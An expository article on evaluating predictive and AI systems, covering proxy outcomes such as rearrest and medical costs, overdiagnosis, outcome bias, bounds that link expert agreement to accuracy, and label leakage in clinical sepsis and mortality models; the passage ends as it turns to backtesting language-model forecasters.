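Before the correction, the model flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without it, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44. Giving all 894 women the extensive operation would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model's accuracy of 79 percent does not show how small this difference was.

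### Rearrest and reoffending

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest about the recorded event, but that event may not be what matters for the decision. The difference between a decision's goal and the outcome used to score it is called the *construct gap*. Georgia wanted to know who would commit another crime, but the contest scored teams on how well they predicted who would be arrested.

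Whether a crime leads to an arrest depends heavily on where it happens. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analyzed about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 percent in the Nashville area.

Suppose a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each have a 40 percent chance of committing an assault that police hear about. At those arrest rates, the man in Memphis has about a 10 percent chance of arrest and the man in Nashville about 22 percent. A model that gives both men 40 percent is right about their behavior, but it will tend to have a worse Brier score than a model that gives them 10 and 22 percent.

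Arrest rates also vary by type of crime. Police made arrests in roughly a quarter of the rapes and 70 percent of the murders in the data, so a tool scored on rearrest may underestimate the danger from sex offenders. The share of all crimes that lead to arrest is even lower than these rates suggest, because victims reported only about two in five violent victimizations to police in 2019.

Errors in arrest records vary in size and direction by crime and by place, so an evaluator can't fix them with one adjustment for race. Critics of risk tools often worry that these records exaggerate offending by Black people. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for crimes such as drug and traffic offenses, which police often find by looking for them. For violent crime, however, police made an arrest more often when the offender was white (56 percent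 of incidents) than when the offender was Black (42 percent). Much of this gap came from geography, because Memphis had a low arrest rate and a high share of Black offenders. Within the city, arrest rates were similar for both groups.

Earlier arrests are also among the main inputs to risk tools, and they have the same flaws as later arrests. So a tool can score well partly by detecting where police tend to make arrests.

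The best-known comparisons of people and risk tools scored predictions against these records. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts. They asked 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. A simple formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which has 137. Because the study used rearrest to measure new crimes, it marked participants wrong when they correctly predicted a crime that police never solved.

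Lin and colleagues repeated the test and got almost the same result: people were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. But the participants in both experiments had learned after every answer whether it was right, and judges rarely get such feedback. The researchers therefore tried other conditions, including some without feedback. When the task was to predict violent rearrest, which happened to only 11 percent of defendants, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people with feedback 83 percent, and people without it 60 percent. The participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was.

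Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would also be right 89 percent of the time, so this is not a decisive win for COMPAS. Ranking people by risk is a better test. In another dataset, where 9 percent of people returned to prison, participants read fuller descriptions and got no feedback. The half of the group they considered riskiest contained 58 percent of those who returned, hardly better than the 50 percent expected from a random half. For an existing risk tool, the figure was 74 percent, and for the researchers' own statistical model it was 80 percent. The tools therefore seem to have a real advantage, but it is in predicting what the justice system will record.

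### Health costs and health needs

An evaluator who checks only the recorded outcome can miss a construct gap. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used tool that helps US health systems choose patients for programs offering extra nursing and appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest health needs. The tool's developers then used future medical costs as a proxy for need.

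The researchers linked the tool's scores to insurance claims and medical records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The tool appeared fair in the claims data. At the median risk score, for instance, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

According to medical records, among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score. Their scores were no higher because the tool predicted costs, and Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transportation and time off work, as well as distrust and discrimination. Even a tool that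 predicted costs perfectly would have rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

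The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. The 3 percent of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. An evaluator who ranked the two models by how well they predicted costs would have picked the cost model, which overlooked more of the sick Black patients.

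Chronic conditions are also only a proxy for need, since people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. The sickest patients may not be the ones extra appointments would help most. But conditions and test results are closer to the goal than bills are, and the hospital already had them on file.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes how a fairness check based on a proxy can hide unfairness on the real goal when the link between the two differs between groups. Attempts to make the model fairer on the proxy, such as fitting a separate model for each group, can even make it less fair on the goal. Outcomes other than costs and arrests have this weakness too. For example, a child-welfare agency that scores a tool by whether children enter foster care is partly scoring it against the agency's own decisions.

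### Cancers that would never have caused harm

A biopsy result is a pathologist's opinion about cells under a microscope, so a cancer confirmed by biopsy is an outcome that contains expert judgment, though it seems much more reliable than an arrest or a medical bill. Elmore and colleagues found that pathologists often disagree about atypia.

In 2019, the physicians Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that more careful reading wouldn't solve the problem. They hold that there is no single right answer to what counts as cancer (Riboldi, 2020, *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*). Some abnormalities meet the pathologists' definition but would never cause symptoms or death. Diagnosing one of these is *overdiagnosis*, and it may lead to surgery or other treatment that can only do harm. Healthcare IT News quotes their clinical definition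 of cancer as a tumor "destined to cause symptoms". Applying that definition requires knowing what the tumor will do later, but a biopsy shows only the cells on the day it was taken.

Overdiagnosis can make the worse of two systems look better. Suppose that biopsies confirm 100 cancers in a group of women, 80 of which would eventually cause harm. One AI flags 76 of the harmful cancers and none of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 76 percent. Another flags 70 of the harmful cancers and all 20 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 90 percent. The second AI scores higher even though it misses more harmful cancers and sends 20 women for treatment they don't need.

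Nobody can sort real cancers this way, because removing a tumor makes it impossible to see what it would have done. The same uncertainty affects Kelly and colleagues' mammography results, where the AI got credit for flagging 198 cancers that screening did not find until three years later. An unknown number of those might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are somewhat better evidence, since many are found through symptoms.

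Adamson and Welch suggest training AI systems to use three categories: cases that a diverse panel of pathologists all call cancer, cases they all call benign, and cases on which they disagree. Doctors could then examine the disputed cases more closely and perhaps treat them less aggressively. This would help with borderline biopsies, but a whole panel can call a tumor cancer even if it would never have grown. Counting deaths from cancer would come closer to measuring what patients care about, but such deaths are rare among women at a routine screening, take years to occur, and depend on treatment as well as diagnosis.

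### Good decisions that end badly

Even an outcome that matches the goal perfectly depends partly on luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described decisions to students and asked how good the thinking behind them was. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8 percent of patients. Some students read that the operation had succeeded, and others read that the man had died.

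Across five studies of medical decisions and gambles, the students judged the decision-maker more favorably when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had. Students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Baron and Hershey called this *outcome bias*.

Evaluators in the experiment knew everything the doctor knew, which removed the best justification for judging the decision by its result. Outside the laboratory, evaluators seldom know that much, so a patient's death is some evidence that the doctor overlooked something, though weak evidence when one in twelve patients would have died anyway.

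Defenders of outcome scores reply that luck averages out over many comparable cases. Suppose again that each parolee has a 30 percent chance of rearrest. One forecaster says 0.3 every time, and another says 0.1. The table shows how often the accurate forecaster has the better average Brier score, assuming that the cases are independent:

| Number of cases | Accurate forecaster ahead | Tied | Behind |
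|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 10 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| 100 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

With a single case, the worse forecaster usually gets the better score, because the most likely result is no arrest and that forecaster's 0.1 is closer to zero. With 100 cases, luck hardly affects which forecaster scores better. An evaluator would need many more cases to tell apart two forecasters whose forecasts were closer together.

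In parole or mammography, where there are thousands of similar cases, luck should largely average out. More cases reduce only the effect of luck, however. An evaluator who added another 100,000 assaults from Memphis would get a more precise estimate of who is arrested there, but would learn nothing about the offenders police never caught.

The reply also fails for rare disasters. Suppose a kind of decision has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. Over 1,000 such decisions, there is a 37 percent chance of no catastrophe, in which case a system that rated the risk as zero would have a perfect Brier score. Even if exactly one catastrophe happened, that system's Brier score would be 0.001000, compared with 0.000999 for a system that stated the risk correctly. The logarithmic score would separate the two systems sharply only after a catastrophe, when it would give an infinite penalty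 to the system that had rated the risk as zero.

Luck doesn't average out when many cases share it. If a bank approves 10,000 mortgages just before a housing crash, their outcomes are not 10,000 independent tests of its judgment.

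## How much one score tells about the other

Evaluators can usually measure expert agreement long before they know the outcomes, so they would like to infer from it how often the AI is right. Suppose experts are right about 80 of 100 scans, and an AI gives the same yes-or-no answer as the experts on 90 of them. The AI could be right about as few as 70 scans, if the experts were right about all ten where the AI disagreed with them, or as many as 90, if the experts were wrong about all ten.

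To find the limits in general, let $a$ be the share of cases on which the AI agrees with the experts, $e$ the share on which the experts are right, and $w$ the share on which the AI disagrees with them and is right. The experts are wrong on $1-e$ of the cases, and the AI repeats their mistake on $1-e-w$. The AI and the experts are therefore right together on $a-(1-e-w)$ of the cases. Adding the cases that the AI alone gets right gives

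$$\text{AI accuracy} = a + e - 1 + 2w$$

The value of $w$ cannot be larger than the AI's disagreement rate, $1-a$, or the experts' error rate, $1-e$. It cannot be negative, and it cannot be smaller than $1-e-a$, because the AI can repeat at most $a$ mistakes. Putting these limits into the formula gives

$$|a+e-1| \;\le\; \text{AI accuracy} \;\le\; 1-|a-e|$$

Three systems scored against the same experts show what this does to a ranking:

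| | Agreement with the experts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the experts | 100% | 80% |
| AI in the example | 90% | 70% to 90% |
| Perfect AI | 80% | 100% |

The perfect AI has the lowest agreement rate, at 80 percent. The evaluator can't tell from that rate that the AI is perfect, because another AI with the same rate could be right only 60 percent of the time.

When $a + e \geq 1$, the width of the range is twice the smaller of the AI's disagreement rate and the experts' error rate. If the experts are right 98 percent of the time, the range is at most four percentage points wide, and agreement is a good substitute for accuracy. Agreement is a poor substitute when experts often make mistakes, which is also when a better system would be most useful.

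With more than two possible answers, such as the five grades of retinopathy, the AI and the experts can disagree and both be wrong. The upper limit stays the same, and the lower limit changes only if $a + e < 1$, when it becomes zero.

An evaluator without outcomes doesn't know the experts' accuracy, $e$, either. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that agreement among experts can put an upper limit on their average accuracy. In a simple version of the argument, two experts are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent or tend to coincide. Both are right on at least $e^2$ of the cases, so they agree on at least that many. If they agree on 81 percent, neither can be right more than 90 percent of the time. They could be right much less often, since they may share mistakes.

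The same paper treats an AI's rate of agreement with the experts' combined answer as a lower limit on its true accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, this holds only if the AI disagrees with the combined answer in at least half of the cases where that answer is wrong. An AI trained to reproduce the experts' labels may disagree less often than that.

### The limit for correlations

When the AI gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, evaluators often use correlations. Let $r_{AE}$ be the correlation between the AI's scores and the experts' ratings, and $r_{EY}$ the correlation between the experts' ratings and the outcome. The AI's correlation with the outcome must lie within

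$$r_{AE}\,r_{EY} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AE}^2)(1-r_{EY}^2)}$$

If an AI's decisions have a correlation of 0.9 with the experts' decisions, and the experts' decisions have a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes, the AI's correlation with outcomes can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. So an AI that closely tracks the experts could predict outcomes far better than they do, or hardly at all.

The formula comes from geometry. If we draw each set of scores as an arrow, the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. If the AI's arrow is 26 degrees from the experts' and the experts' is 60 degrees from the outcome's, the AI's arrow must be between 34 and 86 degrees from the outcome's, so the correlation between the AI's scores and the outcome is between about 0.07 and 0.83.

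The AI's place in this range depends on whether it knows anything that the experts don't. Statisticians measure this with a partial correlation, $\rho$, which compares the parts of the AI's scores and of the outcome that the experts' ratings cannot predict:

$$r_{AY} = r_{AE}\,r_{EY} + \rho\sqrt{(1-r_{AE}^2)(1-r_{EY}^2)}$$

If $\rho$ is zero, the AI's correlation with the outcome is 0.45, slightly below the experts' 0.5. A $\rho$ of only about 0.13 is enough for the AI to match them.

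### Models that beat the experts they imitate

An AI trained only on experts' answers can predict outcomes better than the experts do. Psychologists found the same for simple formulas more than half a century ago.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate linear formula to predict each psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas.

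Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons. But the gain was small, and the "outcome" was itself a diagnosis by clinicians. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, notes that those clinicians had more extensive information.

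Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, and this random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula keeps the weight that the psychologist usually gives to each score and drops the variation. It also drops any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express. An equation from earlier research on judgment separates the two effects:

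$$r_{\text{expert}} = r_{\text{model}}\,R + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

Here $r_{\text{expert}}$ and $r_{\text{model}}$ are the expert's and the model's correlations with the outcome, $R$ is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the model's, and $R_e$ is the best possible linear formula's correlation with the outcome. $C$ measures the expert's insight beyond the linear formula. For the typical psychologist, $R$ was 0.77, so inconsistency and other departures from the formula reduced the correlation with the outcome from 0.31 to about 0.24. Insight beyond the formula added back about 0.05.

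Dawes questioned whether the experts' weights had much to do with it. With a colleague, he had built formulas that used the right variables and the right signs (such as a plus for higher test scores) but chose the size of each weight at random. The table shows average correlations with the outcome in five sets of data:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
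|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five, and equal weights did better in all five. The models of the judges therefore seem to have succeeded mostly because they were consistent and used sensible variables. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information.

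Dawes describes a study of Hodgkin's disease in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died. The pathologists recorded several features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to survival times could predict survival from the features the same pathologists had recorded.

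### When imitation fails

The formula in the Hodgkin's study worked because the researcher had fitted it to survival. Fitting it to the pathologists' overall ratings would not have helped. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, report that a model of those ratings had a correlation with survival 0.01 lower than the ratings themselves had. A model that imitates experts also copies any consistent errors in how they weigh the evidence.

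Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies of this kind and found that models generally did better than the people they imitated, with no clear difference between experts and novices. Among the exceptions was a study in which clinicians estimated people's IQs from inkblot tests, and models of the clinicians did worse than the clinicians, by 0.14 to 0.17 in correlation. The clinicians may have noticed combinations of signs that a weighted sum misses. Each clinician had also judged only 30 profiles with ten variables, which is very little data for fitting a formula. In another study of the same task, the models did better by 0.05.

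Imitation also helps less if the evaluator has already averaged many experts' ratings, because averaging removes much of the same inconsistency. The average rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model of a single psychologist. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

Language models can benefit in a similar way. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on a single expert can outperform that expert if the expert gives a best answer part of the time and a random answer otherwise. The model must always choose its most probable answer instead of reproducing the expert's spread of answers.

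*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each of 100 experts knew 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest, but the model got more than 80 percent right when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

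The model did so well because the simulated experts made independent mistakes, so no single wrong answer was as common as the right one. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, but found that a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about subjects they know well.

### Knee pain and prostate cancer

Two medical studies from 2021 compared AI systems with both experts and patients' experience. In the first, US researchers used X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists grade the damage on a scale from 0 to 4, but the researchers trained a neural network mainly to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. They then tested it on 1,295 patients left out of the training.

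Black patients reported knee pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did, on a 100-point scale. This gap shrank by only 9 percent when comparing patients with the same standard grade from a radiologist, but by 43 percent when comparing patients with the same AI score. The X-rays therefore contained information about the pain that the standard grade missed. The results from the grade alone had seemed to suggest that most of the gap came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

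The radiologists' grade and other standard measurements accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the AI's score. But when the researchers used both the AI's score and the radiologists' grade to predict pain, the AI's score still helped and the grade no longer made a significant difference. This is the same kind of test as the partial correlation above.

The radiologists' grade describes damage to the joint, not pain, so the study doesn't show that they graded the X-rays incorrectly. The AI's score explained 16 percent of the variation in pain and the grade explained 10 percent, so neither predicted pain well. But the AI's score also predicted who would be in severe pain at later visits, even among patients with the same pain at the start.

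The second study concerned prostate cancer, which pathologists sort into five grade groups by the tumor's growth patterns. In *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021) used pathologists' labels to train an AI to recognize these patterns. They then tested how well it predicted death from prostate cancer among men who had had their prostates removed at an Austrian hospital.

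For 1,517 of the men, the researchers could compare the AI with the grade in the original pathology report. They used the C-index, a version of AUROC for events that happen at different times. The AI scored 0.87 and the pathologists 0.79. Only 53 of the men had died of the disease, so the size of the AI's advantage is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15).

This AI learned from pathologists to recognize the patterns, but the researchers used the deaths to decide how much each pattern should count, much as was done for the Hodgkin's disease formula. The AI also measured the exact percentage of each pattern, while the pathologists' grade had only five levels. The original reports came from routine practice during years when grading rules were changing, so specialists using current rules might have done better.

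A later study found no such advantage. Oliveira, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Pathologist and Artificial Intelligence-based Grading for Prediction of Metastatic Outcomes*, tested how well a different AI's grades predicted whether the cancer would spread in 777 men. The AI and the pathologists both had a C-index of 0.77. The researchers note that most AI systems for grading prostate cancer had been tested only for agreement with pathologists.

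In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) applied an AI system to 10,366 tissue samples from 1,028 Swedish men. Its agreement with the main pathologist, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.86 over all samples and about 0.7 over those that contained cancer. Men in the AI's highest grade group died of prostate cancer at about five to seven times the rate of men in its lowest cancer grade. But the researchers had no comparable overall grade from pathologists for each man, so they could not test whether the AI predicted deaths better or worse than pathologists did.

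Some of the AI's disagreements in the Swedish study were clearly mistakes. It classified 58 men with cancer as having none, and 18 of them died of the disease. The researchers selected about as many men who died of prostate cancer as men who didn't, so doctors would not see this death rate in ordinary practice. A reader could not learn of such cases from the kappa of 0.86 alone.

### Looking at the disagreements

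To find out whether an AI is more accurate than the experts, an evaluator needs outcomes only for the cases on which they disagree. On all the others, they are both right or both wrong. If $q$ is the share of the disagreements in which the AI is right, then for yes-or-no decisions

$$\text{AI accuracy} = e + (1-a)(2q-1)$$

When there are two possible answers, the AI is more accurate than the experts if it is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. The evaluator doesn't need to know the experts' accuracy to make this comparison. When there are more than two possible answers, the AI's lead in accuracy is the share of all cases that only the AI gets right minus the share that only the experts get right.

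Collecting outcomes only for cases where the experts and the AI disagree can greatly reduce follow-up. Suppose an evaluator obtains outcomes for 100 disagreements in the opening example, and the AI is right in 60 of them. The AI's estimated accuracy across all cases is then two percentage points higher than the experts', with a margin of error of about two points. A random sample would need about 1,000 cases for the same precision, because only one in ten would be a disagreement.

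Wulczyn and colleagues examined cases where an AI and pathologists graded prostate cancer differently. Of the 436 men whom pathologists had put in the three highest grade groups, the AI put 181 in the two lowest, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer. Such deaths were rare in the whole group, but at the average rate about six of the 181 would have died. The researchers had set the AI's groups to be the same sizes as the pathologists', so the AI must also have moved 181 men from the two lowest groups to the three highest. The evaluator has to check both sets of men, because most men survive whatever their grade, and an AI that only lowered grades would look good on the first set. In this study, survival also tended to be worse where the AI's grade was higher than the pathologists'.

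*Predicting prostate cancer grade reclassification on active surveillance* studied men whose cancers doctors were monitoring instead of treating. Among 138 men first diagnosed with the lowest grade, those whose biopsies an AI graded higher had about three times the odds of a rapid or extreme increase in grade later. When specialist pathologists reviewed the same biopsies, their upgrades had no significant association with such an increase. This is only modest evidence for the AI, because the group was small and the later grade was itself a pathologist's opinion.

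Outcomes may be hardest to get for the cases where the AI and the experts disagree, because the experts' decision often determines whether anyone finds out who was right. An evaluator can still narrow the range of possible accuracy for the AI by learning where the experts are reliable. Suppose that, in the opening example, past follow-up shows that the experts are right on all 70 easy scans but on only 10 of the 30 hard ones. If eight of the AI's ten disagreements are on easy scans, those eight are mistakes. The AI could be right or wrong on the two hard scans, so it is right on 70 to 74 of the 100 scans, compared with 80 for the experts.

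## Label leakage: when the answer is already in the inputs

An AI may also predict outcomes better than experts because its inputs already contain the answer, a problem called label leakage. In practice, that information would be missing or come too late to be useful, so a system that scores well in the evaluation is little help.

Leakage happens in three main ways. A record may include information that hospital staff added after the time when the AI should make its prediction. A record may also show what a doctor already suspects, for example through an order for antibiotics, and the AI may just repeat that suspicion. And when an evaluator tests a language model's forecasts on past events, the result may be in the model's training data, available through a search engine, or possible to work out from the question.

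### Records that staff complete later

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with stomach pain, and the record on the first day lists only the pain. Doctors then find appendicitis, and over the next few days the patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. A researcher who downloads the record a year later sees every diagnosis, and a model that gets them all as inputs can use the cardiac arrest to "predict" the death.

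Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a similar example in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* and tested how much such diagnoses reveal. From the records of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, they trained three standard models to predict which patients would die there, using only the diagnostic codes from the same stay. The models had AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that had used many other parts of the same records.

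Hospitals finalize these billing codes only after the patient has left or died. In one of the models, cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by about 113, and a palliative care visit by about 98, but predicting death from a code for brain death doesn't help a doctor.

Removing the obvious codes would not solve the problem. In one model, the code for a minor injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code. The researchers attribute this to staff documenting small problems when a patient is stable, which makes the code a sign of a low risk of death.

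Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted events during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnostic codes from that same stay, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review did not measure how much the codes raised the scores in those 37 studies. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, would have done little harm, because doctors usually know on the first day that a patient has the condition. The researchers suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but say they have no evidence.

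Even the length of a record can reveal the answer. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, describe a model they built at Duke University's health system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. Its AUROC was 0.936 on past patients and 0.937 on a later group. The team then ran a two-month silent trial, in which the model ran on live data but its results were not shown to the doctors treating the children. They expected about two alarms a day and got about 30. The model set off an alarm for almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

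The cause was the way the team had prepared the past records. If a child developed sepsis, they cut off the record when the child met the criteria, after an average of 39.6 hours. They kept the other children's records until the end of the stay, after an average of 77.3 hours. The software filled up short records with zeros, and a later step in the calculation let the model use the number of zeros to make its predictions. The model therefore learned to associate short records with sepsis, although in live use every child who has just arrived has a short record.

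When the team removed that step and retrained the model, its AUROC on past patients was 0.782. The change may have made the model worse in other ways too, so leakage may not account for the whole drop. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes this way of cutting records as a common source of leakage.

### Orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion

Some inputs are recorded before the model makes its prediction but still contain the answer, because a doctor has already worked it out. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by a large supplier of hospital software. The original version gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and a hospital could alert doctors when the score passed a threshold.

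Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen) and antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input. For example, a doctor might notice that a patient was feverish and confused and order antibiotics at 2:00. The model might then raise its score at 2:15, and the patient might meet the criteria at 2:55. An outcome score would count this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

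A system with no medical knowledge can score well this way. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that doctors order blood cultures beforehand for 40 of the 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A system that flags every patient with a blood culture order has a sensitivity of 80 percent, a specificity of 90 percent and an AUROC of 0.85. The evaluator has scored it on outcomes, but all it does is agree with the doctors. Before the doctors order anything, the system gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

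Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked whether the Epic model had this problem. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score that the model had given before a cutoff, and they tried three cutoffs:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
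|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts sepsis. In the last row, the patients the model flagged were about as likely to develop sepsis as the average patient. The last cutoff affected most sepsis cases, because in 84.8 percent of them doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

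Leakage is probably not the only reason for the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier prediction is harder and the model has less data. The median record contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC dropped too, from 0.60 to 0.51.

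A drop of 0.09 can therefore happen without any information from orders, while the drop for the Epic model was 0.15. The cutoff also changed which model looked better. The Epic model was slightly ahead when the researchers counted predictions until patients met the sepsis criteria, but the comparison model was ahead when they stopped at the first sign of treatment.

### The updated sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems. For predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the range was 0.80 to 0.90.

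This drop is much smaller than the original model's. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) cite both results as a reason to test each model separately, because one model's dependence on doctors' orders doesn't show how much another depends on them.

The new result is encouraging, but the outcome in this study also depended on doctors' judgment. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody treated a patient for sepsis, that patient counted as not having it, and any alert the model raised counted as a false alarm. Doctors could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that made a case count as sepsis. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, so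 this effect was probably not large.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States to avoid the influence of alerts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under a definition of sepsis similar to Wong and colleagues'. It did not fall when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order.

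The paper's discussion nevertheless reports no significant decline. The lower figure may not reflect leakage, because the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of the model's performance, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cutoff. That measure depends heavily on how common sepsis is, so the cutoff may have changed the mix of patients. Yang and colleagues warn that the size of a drop does not measure how much the doctors' judgment contributed.

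### When a doctor's suspicion is a fair input

Whether an input is a problem depends on what the system is for. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (Davis, Matheny and colleagues, 2023) argues that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than the common advice to follow a "no time machine rule". It recommends considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions, and describes real clinical models in which some leakage is appropriate.

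An order for antibiotics, for example, is a poor input for a tool meant to warn doctors about sepsis they haven't noticed, but a reasonable one for a tool that helps an intensive care unit decide which of its patients on antibiotics need the closest watch. Final diagnostic codes spoil a prediction of death during a hospital stay, but they could be useful for predicting who will return to the hospital within a year.

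A hospital can run into problems if it buys a tool designed for one of these purposes and uses it for another. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that relies on test orders may lack its main inputs in places where doctors order fewer tests or recognize illness later. Those places may need the most help.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Researchers who test AI forecasters often don't want to wait months for outcomes, so they use *backtesting*, which means asking the AI about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the answers can still reach the AI.

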